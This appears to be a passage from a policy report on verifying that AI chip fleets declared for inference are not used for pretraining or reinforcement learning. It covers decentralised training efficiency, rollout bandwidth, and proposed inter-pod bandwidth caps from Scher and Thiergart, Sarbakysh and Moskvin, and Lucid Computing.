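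This forecast concerns projects that must gather chips from many owners. Kryś, Sharma and Egan call this decentralised training and distinguish it from distributed training, which joins several clusters. A large cloud company or a government with many inference sites already has the chips, so Epoch AI's main reason for doubt does not apply.

Concentrated ownership could also make oversight easier. In Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*, the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz call fears about decentralized training overstated, because only about a dozen companies own enough data-centre capacity to train a frontier model, even across many sites. An inspector could keep track of those companies, but only by adding up each owner's chips across all its sites, including those declared for inference.

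Rahman concludes that regulators can't safely ignore small groups of chips that have only internet-grade links. His simulation takes the arithmetic the chips perform and reduces it to account for several kinds of loss. Long gaps between exchanges reduce it by 2 to 10%, and compressing the differences reduces it by about 1%. The largest loss comes from averaging groups that have drifted apart, which leaves between 15 and 90% of the useful compute, depending on the model and the number of groups. Splitting a copy of the model between groups adds another loss because the activations are compressed.

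Rahman estimates that a training run equivalent to 10^25 FLOP costs about three times as much when distributed over 100 Mb/s connections as it does in one place. This estimate leaves out a further loss in quality, because groups with little memory have to train a smaller model on more data than is efficient.

The estimate is much less certain for a frontier run. Rahman fitted the main factors to experiments with at most 16 billion parameters and 16 groups, then extrapolated them to models 10 to 300 times as large and up to 250 times as many groups. He is confident that distributed training can exceed the compute thresholds in current and proposed rules, but says the exact figures are very uncertain above 10^26 FLOP. The reference run uses ten times that much compute, and about 2,000 times as much as Covenant-72B, the largest real run of this kind he found.

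Rahman recommends tracking chips and requiring owners to register clusters based on memory as well as computing speed. Memory matters because it limits the size of the model each cluster can train, even when the clusters need very little bandwidth to work together.

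## Reinforcement learning, the part of training that suits an inference fleet

Even with low-communication methods, each group of chips used for pretraining usually has to hold a full training state. The requirements are much lighter for most of the chips used in reinforcement learning, the stage after pretraining in which the model attempts tasks and learns from how well it did. Generating each attempt, called a rollout, is ordinary inference, so a fleet that serves users can do it with little change.

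### The loop and its network traffic

*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the system that moves model weights between chips during reinforcement learning at ByteDance. Some chips generate rollouts, a program or another model scores them, and other chips use the results to update the weights. The new weights then go back to the first group of chips, and the loop typically repeats every few minutes to tens of minutes.

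Generation needs almost no communication between copies of the model, because each copy works on its own prompts. In *INTELLECT-3*, Senghaas, Obeid and colleagues (2025) ran each eight-GPU server as an independent unit and found that total output grew in proportion to the number of servers. During generation, the chips hold the weights and the caches of unfinished rollouts, but no gradients or optimizer values, so they need no more memory than serving does.

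The finished rollouts are small. Each step of INTELLECT-3's training used 4,096 rollouts of at most 65,536 tokens and took about 25 minutes. At eight bytes per token, enough for the token and its probability, the whole fleet would send at most 2 GB per step, or about 11 Mb/s. Some developers also record which experts the model chose for each token. With 49 expert layers and eight experts per token, this adds roughly 400 bytes per token. The total is then about 0.6 Gb/s, which is still very little for hundreds of GPUs.

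Scoring a maths answer with a fixed rule takes almost no accelerator time. *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go* (2026) notes that a learned judge can use a substantial share of the compute, but running a judge is also inference. For tasks such as repairing software, the model needs sandboxes, isolated computers where it can run code. These use ordinary processors and can be at another site.

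The learning step resembles pretraining. In a common method, the model attempts the same task many times, and the learner subtracts the average score from each attempt's score. If successes score 1, failures score 0 and 4 of 16 attempts succeed, the average is 0.25, so each success counts as +0.75 and each failure as −0.25. The update then makes the successful answers more likely. It requires a forward and a backward pass, a full training state and a fast network. Two racks of 72 GB300s would barely hold the reference model's training state, and a developer would want more chips for speed.

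Sending out new weights is the heaviest traffic between the two groups of chips. Sending the reference model's 2 TB of weights to a site every 25 minutes takes about 11 Gb/s, roughly 1/600 of the 6,400 Gb/s that one copy needs for ordinary pretraining. Each site needs only one delivery, because Ye and colleagues' system lets chips fetch the weights from a neighbour that already has them.

In the earlier example of 72-GPU racks with 1 Gb/s per GPU, pretraining had an efficiency penalty of about 22. A rack generating rollouts could download the 2 TB in under four minutes. Even if it stopped work during every download, the penalty would be only about 1.15.

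### Learning from slightly old models

A rollout can take longer than a training step, so the learner has often moved on to newer weights by the time the rollout finishes. The learner can correct for this by comparing each token's probability under the old and new weights. Senghaas and colleagues multiply each token's contribution by the ratio of the two probabilities, and ignore tokens whose ratio is below 0.5 or above 5.

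They also let the generating chips switch to new weights in the middle of a rollout. Without this, each step took more than twice as long. They discard any rollout that spans more than eight versions of the model. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a stricter system that discards rollouts more than one step old. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports that delays of up to four steps did not slow learning in a test on a model with 1.5 billion parameters. That model is small, but larger runs have since worked with similar delays.

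A mismatch between the two kinds of chip can cause more trouble than the delay. Their software may calculate slightly different probabilities from identical weights, and in a mixture-of-experts model a small difference can send a token to another expert. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) reports that using 16-bit numbers on both sides made training more stable. Fleets that serve in 4-bit numbers are still usable. Cursor, which makes coding software, trained with 4-bit numbers in the forward pass to match its inference chips, according to its *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

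### How chip time divides between generating and learning

Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, and learning from it takes about 6. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same figures. Generation is therefore about a quarter of the arithmetic, but memory speed limits it, so the chips reach a much smaller share of their peak speed than during learning. Epoch AI assumes utilisation of 5 to 20% for reinforcement learning as a whole.

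If generation runs at 5% utilisation and learning at 40%, generating a token takes 2 ÷ 0.05 = 40 units of chip time and learning from it takes 6 ÷ 0.40 = 15. Generation therefore takes 40 of every 55 chip-hours, or 73%.

The share rises if the learner uses only some of the rollouts. When every attempt at a task succeeds, or every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average, so the learner gains nothing from them. Jaghouar and colleagues kept generating until they had a full batch of useful rollouts.

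| Share of generated tokens used for learning | Chip time spent generating, at 5% utilisation | At 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| All | 73% | 40% |
| Half | 84% | 57% |
| A quarter | 91% | 73% |
| A tenth | 96% | 87% |

Developers try to avoid this waste. Microsoft AI runs 16 trial rollouts on each task and adds another 128 only if the success rate falls within a chosen range. If half the tasks fell outside it, two tasks would need an average of 160 rollouts instead of 288.

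The share of GPUs used for generation varies widely across published systems. INTELLECT-3 used 73%, the same as in the worked example, though the match is partly luck. Microsoft AI's largest job used 84%. In a smaller test with a 14-billion-parameter model, *OrchestrRL* (2026) used 40 of 72 GPUs, or 56%. *Mage-VL-Cowork* (2026), which trains a model to operate a desktop computer, used only eight GPUs for generation and 24 for learning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports a small setup in which learning took about as long as generation. Generation typically takes a large share in big runs with long rollouts, but not in all reinforcement learning.

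### Five systems that separate the two jobs

INTELLECT-2 is the clearest demonstration of reinforcement learning over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers generated the rollouts on their own GPUs while a central cluster trained the model. Sending 62 GB of weights to all the volunteers took 14 minutes on average, at about 590 Mb/s. A training step took 21 or 22 minutes, so the cluster rarely had to wait.

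Jaghouar and colleagues report that generation used 4.5 times as much compute as learning. By the FLOP figures above, the model would then have learned from fewer than a tenth of the tokens it generated. But 4.5 may instead be the ratio between the capacity of the chips used for generation and that of the chips used for learning.

Prime Intellect also trained INTELLECT-3, but in a single cluster with a 400 Gb/s network. For Composer 2, Cursor spread generation over clusters in the United States and Europe that had no direct connection to the training cluster. The learner uploaded each update to commercial cloud storage, and the other clusters downloaded it. Since each update changes the model only slightly, Cursor sent just the differences, which compressed to a few gigabytes for a trillion-parameter model. At 10 GB per update and 25 minutes per step, the reference model would need only about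 53 Mb/s of bandwidth.

The two largest runs in the table come from 2026 reports by two AI developers, Microsoft AI and Reflection (*Beam Model Technical Report*). In the last column, AIME is a mathematics competition, Terminal-Bench tests command-line work, and SWE-bench Verified tests software repair.

| Model | Parameters (used per token) | Chips for learning and for generation | Delay or update schedule | Result |
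|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-2 | 32 billion | Central cluster; volunteers' mixed GPUs | Two steps | AIME 2025: 64.9%, up from 64.8% |
| INTELLECT-3 | 106 billion (12 billion) | 128 and 352 H200s | At most eight versions | AIME 2025: 88.0%, against 82.0% for the original developer's version |
| Composer 2 | 1.04 trillion (32 billion) | Training cluster; clusters in the US and Europe | New weights every step | Terminal-Bench: 61.7%, up from 47.3% |
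| MAI-Thinking-1 | About 1 trillion (35 billion) | 768 and 4,096 GB300s | New weights at set intervals | SWE-bench Verified: 73.5% |
| Beam | 501 billion (23 billion) | 1,920 and 8,576 GB300s | About five versions on average | SWE-bench Verified: 81.1% |

Beam's generating chips had roughly the 16-bit capacity of 20,000 H100s, little more than 1% of Colossus 2's. Many inference fleets are large enough for a job of that size.

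### The share of compute spent after pretraining

Until recently, the stages after pretraining added little to the total compute used in training. For DeepSeek-V3, post-training took under 0.2% of the GPU-hours. *mSFT* (2026) calculates that post-training was 0.3 to 0.5% of all training FLOP for OLMo 2, a family of open models described in 2025.

Beam's figures are very different. Reflection pretrained it on 6,144 GB300s in just under four weeks, which is at most 4.1 million GPU-hours. The reinforcement learning campaign also lasted four weeks and used up to 10,496 of the same chips, or up to 7.1 million GPU-hours. Reinforcement learning took up to 63% of the two stages' combined GPU time. Generation alone took up to 5.8 million GPU-hours, more than pretraining. These reinforcement learning estimates are somewhat high if the campaign did not run at its peak size throughout.

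Reinforcement learning's share is smaller when measured in FLOP, because generation uses so little of each chip's peak. If Beam's generating chips ran at 5% utilisation and its learning chips at the 21% that Reflection reports for pretraining, reinforcement learning accounted for about 40% of the FLOP.

Beam is an open-weight model from a relatively new developer, so it may not represent the leading companies. Anthropic's statement about the compute behind its 2026 Claude models does not specify how much went to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* describes the public data on scaling reinforcement learning as thin and says the method has probably become much more efficient since OpenAI's early reasoning models. Reinforcement learning's share of training compute at a frontier company could plausibly be anywhere from a modest fraction to more than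 half.

### What "inference" would cover in a declaration

Companies already generate rollouts on hardware meant for serving. Ye and colleagues explain that the chips best suited to inference may be in a different data centre from the training cluster, because companies buy GPUs in batches. Google recommends its TPU 8i for post-training as well as serving. Even Groq's LPU, which is very poorly suited to pretraining, could in principle generate rollouts if its software can load new weights often enough.

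Some systems combine serving and reinforcement learning even more closely. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes inference software that handles both customers' requests and rollouts. *ROSE* (2026) describes running rollouts on GPUs while they serve users, with a separate training cluster sending new weights. An operator could truthfully declare such a fleet as inference while it did most of the computation for reinforcement learning.

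An inspector who has shown that a fleet would be bad at pretraining has learned very little about its use in post-training. An agreement therefore has to specify which of the two it limits. If it limits only pretraining, slow networks and small memories remain useful evidence. If it limits post-training too, an inspector needs to know where the fleet's outputs go and how often its weights change, because the hardware is little evidence of whether the fleet is used for post-training.

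A compute threshold that counts only the learner's arithmetic leaves out a quarter of the FLOP when every rollout is used for training, and 77% when only a tenth of them are. Counting rollouts too would fix this, but operators would have to separate them from ordinary requests in their records.

The learning chips are easier to identify because they must hold a full training state and need a network fit for training. In the two largest runs, they made up 16 to 18% of the total and formed clusters that were small by frontier standards. Microsoft AI's had only 768 chips, so an inspector looking only for very large training clusters would overlook it.

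### The need for a strong pretrained model

Arguably, a limit on pretraining is enough, because reinforcement learning needs a capable model to start from. If the model never succeeds at a task, there is nothing to reinforce. For example, in early tests for INTELLECT-2, scores barely improved until the team removed problems that were too hard or too easy for the model.

Cursor also found that better pretraining leads to better results from reinforcement learning. It gave a 30-billion-parameter model three different amounts of extra pretraining on code, then put each version through the same reinforcement learning. The versions that predicted code better after the extra pretraining earned higher rewards in reinforcement learning.

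However, strong pretrained models already exist, and anyone can download some of them. INTELLECT-3 started from GLM-4.5-Air-Base, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai. After further training, it beat Z.ai's own finished version on all six tests that Senghaas and colleagues reported. The whole project used 512 H200s for two months, or about 740,000 GPU-hours, which is roughly a thousandth of the H100-hours needed for the reference run. The gains did not come from reinforcement learning alone, because the team first trained the model on examples that included reasoning written by DeepSeek's R1.

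Cursor built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, an open model with a trillion parameters. Training raised the model's score on Cursor's own coding benchmark from 36.0% to 61.3%, close to the 63.9% that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored at the time. The gain on SWE-bench Multilingual was much smaller, and it almost disappears if the baseline is the score that Kimi's developer reported. The improvement came from both reinforcement learning and the extra pretraining on code that Cursor did beforehand. Drafters of an agreement that limits pretraining would have to decide whether it covers this kind of continued pretraining on an existing model.

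INTELLECT-2 improved very little on its starting model, QwQ-32B, which had already been through extensive reinforcement learning. Jaghouar and colleagues think a better starting model or better tasks would have helped. So the gain from further reinforcement learning depends on how much the original developer has already done.

Some researchers suspect that reinforcement learning only makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. If so, the pretrained model would largely determine how far reinforcement learning could improve it. Cursor's results are evidence against this, because the chance of at least one success in several attempts rose along with the average score. In runs by Reflection and by Senghaas and colleagues, scores were still rising when training ended. Microsoft AI describes its own gains as log-linear, which means that each further gain of the same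 size requires multiplying the amount of training by a constant factor. If a limit covered only pretraining, a developer that already had a strong model could therefore keep improving it mostly on chips declared for inference, though each equal gain would take more training than the last.

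## Limits on network bandwidth as a way to make a declaration binding

Most of the fleets examined so far could pretrain a model regardless of what their owners declared, because they had a fast network or could add one for much less than the chips had cost. One proposed agreement would prevent this by capping the flow of data between small groups of accelerators, usually called pods. Users' prompts and answers would fit under the cap, but the gradients that copies of a model exchange during pretraining would not. Inspectors could then check a physical limit instead of relying on a statement about use.

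### From the Fixed Set to capped cables

Gabriel Kulp and colleagues introduced the idea in 2024 under the name "Fixed Set". *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) explains how it would work. Chips in a pod could exchange data at high speed only with each other, and links outside the pod would be very slow. The chips would test for unauthorised changes, such as an extra chip or altered firmware, and stop working if they found any. In a more flexible version, every chip would have a cryptographic identity, and a regulator would set how many other chips each one could connect to.

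Such chips would first have to be designed and made. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that nobody has yet built the enforced restriction, although products such as the H100 already have fast links within a pod. Sealed pods would also be hard to maintain. At the rate of GPU and memory faults in Meta's Llama 3 log, a 72-GPU pod would have about six such faults a year. Some would require a new chip, and O'Gara and colleagues list secure replacement as an open problem.

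Limits installed in the building are quicker to introduce than limits built into the chip, as *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) points out, but they depend on continued oversight of the site. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart proposed a limit of this kind, using network equipment with a physical switch that allows either a very low bandwidth, such as 1 megabit per second, or the usual 400 gigabits per second. Inspectors would check the switch, with the help of cameras, and would not need to see the operator's code, data or model weights. The aim is to make a large training run take about 100 times as long. Scher and Thiergart think the equipment could be ready in under two years.

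A limit that an operator can add to existing chips is also easy to remove, which Scher and Thiergart count as both a benefit and a weakness. The parties could relax the limit if large training runs became safe, but a government that left the agreement could soon restore its clusters to full speed.

### The gap between gradients and tokens

Scher and Thiergart based their example on Llama 3 405B and pods of 128 H100s. At two bytes each, the model's gradients take up about 810 GB. In ordinary training, every pod would send and receive that much in each 6.2-second step, or about 131 GB per second in each direction. The same pod could read prompts at roughly 40,000 tokens per second. At 17 bits per token, inference therefore needs about 85 kB per second, and training needs about 1.5 million times as much.

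Sarbakysh and Moskvin made a similar estimate for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Its gradients take up 1.34 TB, and each copy of the model sends and receives them once per step. If a step lasts 10 seconds, that comes to about 2.7 × 10^11 bytes per second, which they round to 10^11. For inference, they assume a 72-GPU pod that handles 10,000 tokens per second per GPU at two bytes per token, which comes to 1.4 × 10^6 bytes per second, or roughly 10^6. The rounded figure for training is 100,000 times the one for inference.

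Measurements from a working cluster support these estimates for training. *SAKURAONE* (2026), a study of a cluster used to develop language models, reports that traffic through the switches in one pod reached 45 GB per second at the peak of one job and ranged from 250 to 630 GB per second during another. That range includes traffic from a smaller job running at the same time.

Low-communication training greatly narrows the gap between the bandwidth needed for training and for inference, which leaves a drafter less choice about where to set the cap. Scher and Thiergart assumed that a developer could send 100 times less data per exchange and exchange it 100 times less often, which reduces the bandwidth needed for training from 131 GB per second to 13 MB per second. To slow even that kind of training about a hundredfold, they suggested a cap of 1 Mb/s, or 125 kB per second, which is only about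 one and a half times the bandwidth they calculated for inference.

They also considered a run in which each pod holds different layers of a very deep model and passes activations to the next. Even with activations compressed a hundredfold, this run would process tokens about 2,000 times more slowly than Meta's.

### The July 2026 prototype

Sarbakysh and Moskvin tested a limit on real hardware, though on a very small scale. They used two servers with two A100s each, joined by a 100 Gb/s Ethernet link. A program on each server counted the bytes crossing the link and reported them every 15 seconds to a database, which raised an alarm when traffic passed a threshold.

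The training tests used Llama 3.1 8B and a mixture-of-experts model with 3.7 billion parameters. Traffic between the servers averaged about 1 GB per second in one comparison and 2 to 3 GB per second in others. When the servers answered text requests with Llama 2 70B, traffic averaged about 10 kB per second, at least 100,000 times less.

They also tested whether images and video would exceed a low limit, as Scher and Thiergart had feared. At one request every two seconds, generating images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels produced traffic peaks of about 700 kB per second. Generating text at the same request rate produced far lower peaks. Five-second video clips produced less traffic than images because each clip took so long to compute.

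Based on these results, Sarbakysh and Moskvin chose a limit of 1 MB per second. All three kinds of inference stayed below it once the model had loaded, and the researchers judged that training could not finish in a reasonable time under it. Their baseline training run sent more than 10 TB between the servers. Sending that much data would take about 116 days at 1 MB per second, compared with less than an hour and a half at 2 GB per second.

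The last test used DiLoCo, with an exchange between the servers every 500 steps. Total traffic fell about a hundredfold, to roughly 100 GB. The monitor still detected the run easily, because each exchange produced a burst of 150 to 200 MB per second. But under a hard cap of 1 MB per second, 100 GB would take only about 28 hours to send. The cap slows DiLoCo far less than it slows ordinary training, which is why Scher and Thiergart wanted such a low cap.

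Sarbakysh and Moskvin acknowledge that their monitoring program runs on the operator's own servers, so a dishonest operator could easily falsify the program's reports. A treaty would need equipment that both sides trust. They point to a separate 2026 prototype by Amodo that limits bandwidth with dedicated network processors, which may be a step toward such equipment.

Loading a model's weights into the pod also exceeds the bandwidth limit. Suggested solutions are to judge traffic by its total over a longer period, allow rare exceptions, or have a trusted server check the weights before they enter the pod.

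The most serious weakness is the test's small scale. Four GPUs running small models cannot show how a production service behaves, and the bandwidth limit used would be too low for a rack. The paper's estimate for DeepSeek-R1 on 72 GPUs, 1.4 MB per second, already exceeds it. If every GPU in a rack produced as much image traffic as the A100s did, the rack would need about 25 MB per second, and newer GPUs generate images faster. The limit therefore has to grow with the pod's serving capacity.

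### Lucid Computing's design for 72-GPU pods

Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* (August 2026) proposes a bandwidth cap for each pod, a single rack of 72 Nvidia GB200s with 13.5 TB of HBM. The company builds verification technology, so it has an interest in the idea succeeding. A device on the rack's outside connection limits traffic to 1 Gb/s (125 MB/s) in each direction, averaged over a minute, which is 14 Mb/s per GPU. A router assigns each user request to a random pod. Cameras, locked enclosures and spot inspections protect the equipment.

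The company sized the cap by estimating the most traffic that a rack doing only inference could need. It assumed that the rack serves a mixture-of-experts model with 6 trillion parameters, its guess at the size of Claude Fable. The rack could read at most about 450,000 tokens per second. As text, those tokens amount to 5 to 6 MB per second, including encryption and formatting. Requests full of images could raise this to between 30 and 60 MB per second, so a cap of 125 MB per second is at least twice what the rack would need.

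Lucid Computing claims that this design would make training a model with 60 trillion parameters, ten times the assumed size of today's largest, at least 350 times as expensive. In its estimate, the model's training state takes up at least 480 TB, so one copy of the model would have to span 16 racks, even if the processors' slower memory held part of it. Each token's activations would cross between racks 15 times in the forward pass and 15 times in the backward pass, with about 32 kB sent each time.

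Without a cap, each rack could train at 12,000 tokens per second, which requires about 11.8 GB per second of activation traffic per rack, or 94 times the cap. Random routing multiplies the penalty by 16, to about 1,500, because only one rack in 16 holds the layers that need a given piece of data. If the developer could compress activations fourfold, the penalty would fall to about 370. The company presents 350 as a cautious minimum.

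The cap therefore accounts for a factor of about 24 and the router for another 16. An agreement that adopted the cap without the router would provide a much weaker safeguard than one that adopted both. The penalty also shrinks in proportion as the cap rises. It would be a factor of about 35 at 10 Gb/s per rack and 3.5 at 100 Gb/s, which a determined government might accept.

An AI research tool based on Claude generated this analysis. Several of its assumptions deliberately favor the developer, such as perfect overlap of communication and arithmetic, so the result should be a minimum. But nobody has tested the figure. When the company published the brief, it had neither built the design nor had outsiders try to break it, though it planned to build a trial version in the following months.

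Even a 370-fold penalty would leave a very large fleet with some capacity to train. By the company's figures, 10,000 such racks could complete a run of about 10^27 FLOP in four days without the limits and in about four years with them. Four years is about 15 times the 100 days that a frontier run normally takes. That is much longer than a company would accept, but it is physically possible.

The table compares the three caps using the 2-trillion-parameter reference model. In ordinary training, each GPU must send about 28 GB of gradients after every 10 seconds of arithmetic. The calculation divides each pod's cap evenly among its GPUs and ignores all other traffic.

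| Proposal | GPUs per pod | Cap per pod | Cap per GPU | Time to send one step's gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 1 Mb/s | 0.008 Mb/s | about 330 days |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 8 Mb/s | 4 Mb/s | about 15 hours |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 1,000 Mb/s | 14 Mb/s | about 4.4 hours |

Even the loosest of these caps would make ordinary pretraining about 1,600 times as expensive. The large differences between the caps matter mainly for low-communication training methods.

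### What a cap costs an honest operator

How much a bandwidth cap would hamper an operator depends mainly on whether each working copy of the model fits inside one pod. An operator who serves text from 72-GPU racks, with a whole model in each rack, would hardly notice a 1 Gb/s cap during normal service.

DeepSeek could not have run its 2025 service under such a cap if the boundary had surrounded each eight-GPU server, because tokens crossed between servers at almost every layer. At 14 Mb/s per GPU, a user would have waited about seven minutes for each token, according to the formula that Zhao and colleagues used.

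DeepSeek would have needed a much larger pod, with at least one four-server unit for processing prompts and one 18-server unit for generating answers. Together, these units have 176 GPUs and 14 TB of HBM, enough to hold V3's entire training state. A pod that size could repeat V3's pretraining by itself in about 21 months. Larger pods restrict honest operators less, but they also allow more training inside the boundary.

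Google's chips make this choice harder. SemiAnalysis' *AI inference glossary* describes a full Ironwood pod as a single machine, but one pod could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three months. An agreement would have to define a pod by its capacity, because the manufacturer's definition would let a frontier-scale training cluster count as one pod. The 64-chip racks that make up an Ironwood pod could be a natural boundary, but Google would then be unable to use its fast links between racks, including to serve models that need more than 64 chips.

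A cap would also be a problem for operators who process prompts on one group of chips and generate answers on another. At the rate calculated earlier from LMSYS's measurements, 72 GPUs processing prompts would send about 260 Gb/s of cached values to the second group, far above Lucid Computing's cap. The operator would have to put both groups in the same pod, and could no longer expand one without the other across the fleet.

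Random routing could be even more expensive. Normally, an operator sends a user's next message to the pod that holds the cache for that conversation. Under Lucid Computing's design, the message would probably go to another pod, which would have to read the whole conversation again. If each of ten messages adds 1,000 tokens, the chips read 10,000 tokens in total with the cache. Without it, they read 1,000, then 2,000 and so on, for a total of 55,000.

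The design would hamper AI agents most, because it also moves web searches and code execution outside the pod and treats each result as a new request. An agent that used a tool 100 times and added 1,000 tokens each time would make the chips process about 5 million tokens instead of 100,000. Sending the cache with each request would not help much. DeepSeek-V3's cache takes up 70 kB per token, so a 1 Gb/s link could carry the cache for fewer than 1,800 tokens per second.

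Lucid Computing allowed for the repeated text when it sized the cap, but it does not estimate the cost of the extra computation. It says the effect of random routing on performance needs more research. The company calls the requirement that pods only run inference the heaviest burden on developers. It expects ordinary text services to need modest changes, and work such as fine-tuning or interactive debugging to be disrupted much more.

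Bandwidth limits also slow model loading, which is a smaller but regular problem. Llama 3 405B would take about 75 days to load at 1 Mb/s, so Scher and Thiergart would allow full speed occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours. At 1 Gb/s, a model with 6 trillion parameters at one byte each would take about 13 hours to load. An operator that changes models several times a day to follow demand would need a similar exception or a trusted local copy.

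Finally, the owner would lose the option of training on spare chips at night. In DeepSeek's fleet, those spare hours were worth about $7 million a year. The cap is meant to prevent large training runs, but it would also stop smaller ones that need several pods, even if the agreement allowed them.

### What a cap would leave unrestricted

A bandwidth cap can support a declaration of inference but not one of scientific simulation, because large simulations also need constant traffic between chips. A cap low enough to block pretraining would block them too. Sarbakysh and Moskvin did not test scientific workloads. O'Gara and colleagues ask how regulators could restrict network equipment without harming other work that relies on it. For machines like Frontier and Alps, there may be no good answer.

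Smaller models also weaken the safeguard. Lucid Computing's figure of 350 depends on a model that needs many racks to hold one copy. At the eight bytes per parameter the company assumes, the reference model's training state would take 16 TB, only a little more than one rack's HBM. The company says its estimate does not cover models that fit in one pod. A 72-GPU rack of Blackwell chips running for a year could supply about as much compute as DeepSeek-V3's pretraining used. That is far below the frontier, but an agreement with a low compute threshold might prohibit a training run of that size.

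A bandwidth cap would do little to restrict reinforcement learning, because generating rollouts is inference. Scher and Thiergart warned of a version of this problem, in which training comes to consist mostly of generating data for models to learn from. Sarbakysh and Moskvin leave the question for later work. A cap could therefore add credibility to a promise not to pretrain models, but it would add less to a promise not to improve existing ones.

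Researchers disagree about how long a cap would keep working against pretraining. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* predicts that its effect will fade quickly as low-communication methods improve. Scher and Thiergart think training will probably continue to need more traffic than inference, though they expect the limits to need revision. Their allowance for a 10,000-fold reduction in traffic has been enough so far. The Covenant-72B training run sent roughly 2,000 times less than ordinary training would have, and its model was much smaller than a frontier model. But a cap that leaves only 50% headroom for genuine inference can't be lowered much, so further progress in these methods would reduce the penalty on training.

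Other checks could cover some of what a cap misses. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all traffic so that a trusted facility can later recompute a sample of the outputs. This check is stronger than a cap but more complicated to build. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports that measuring a GPU's electric current can distinguish training from declared inference, which could help detect training inside a single pod.
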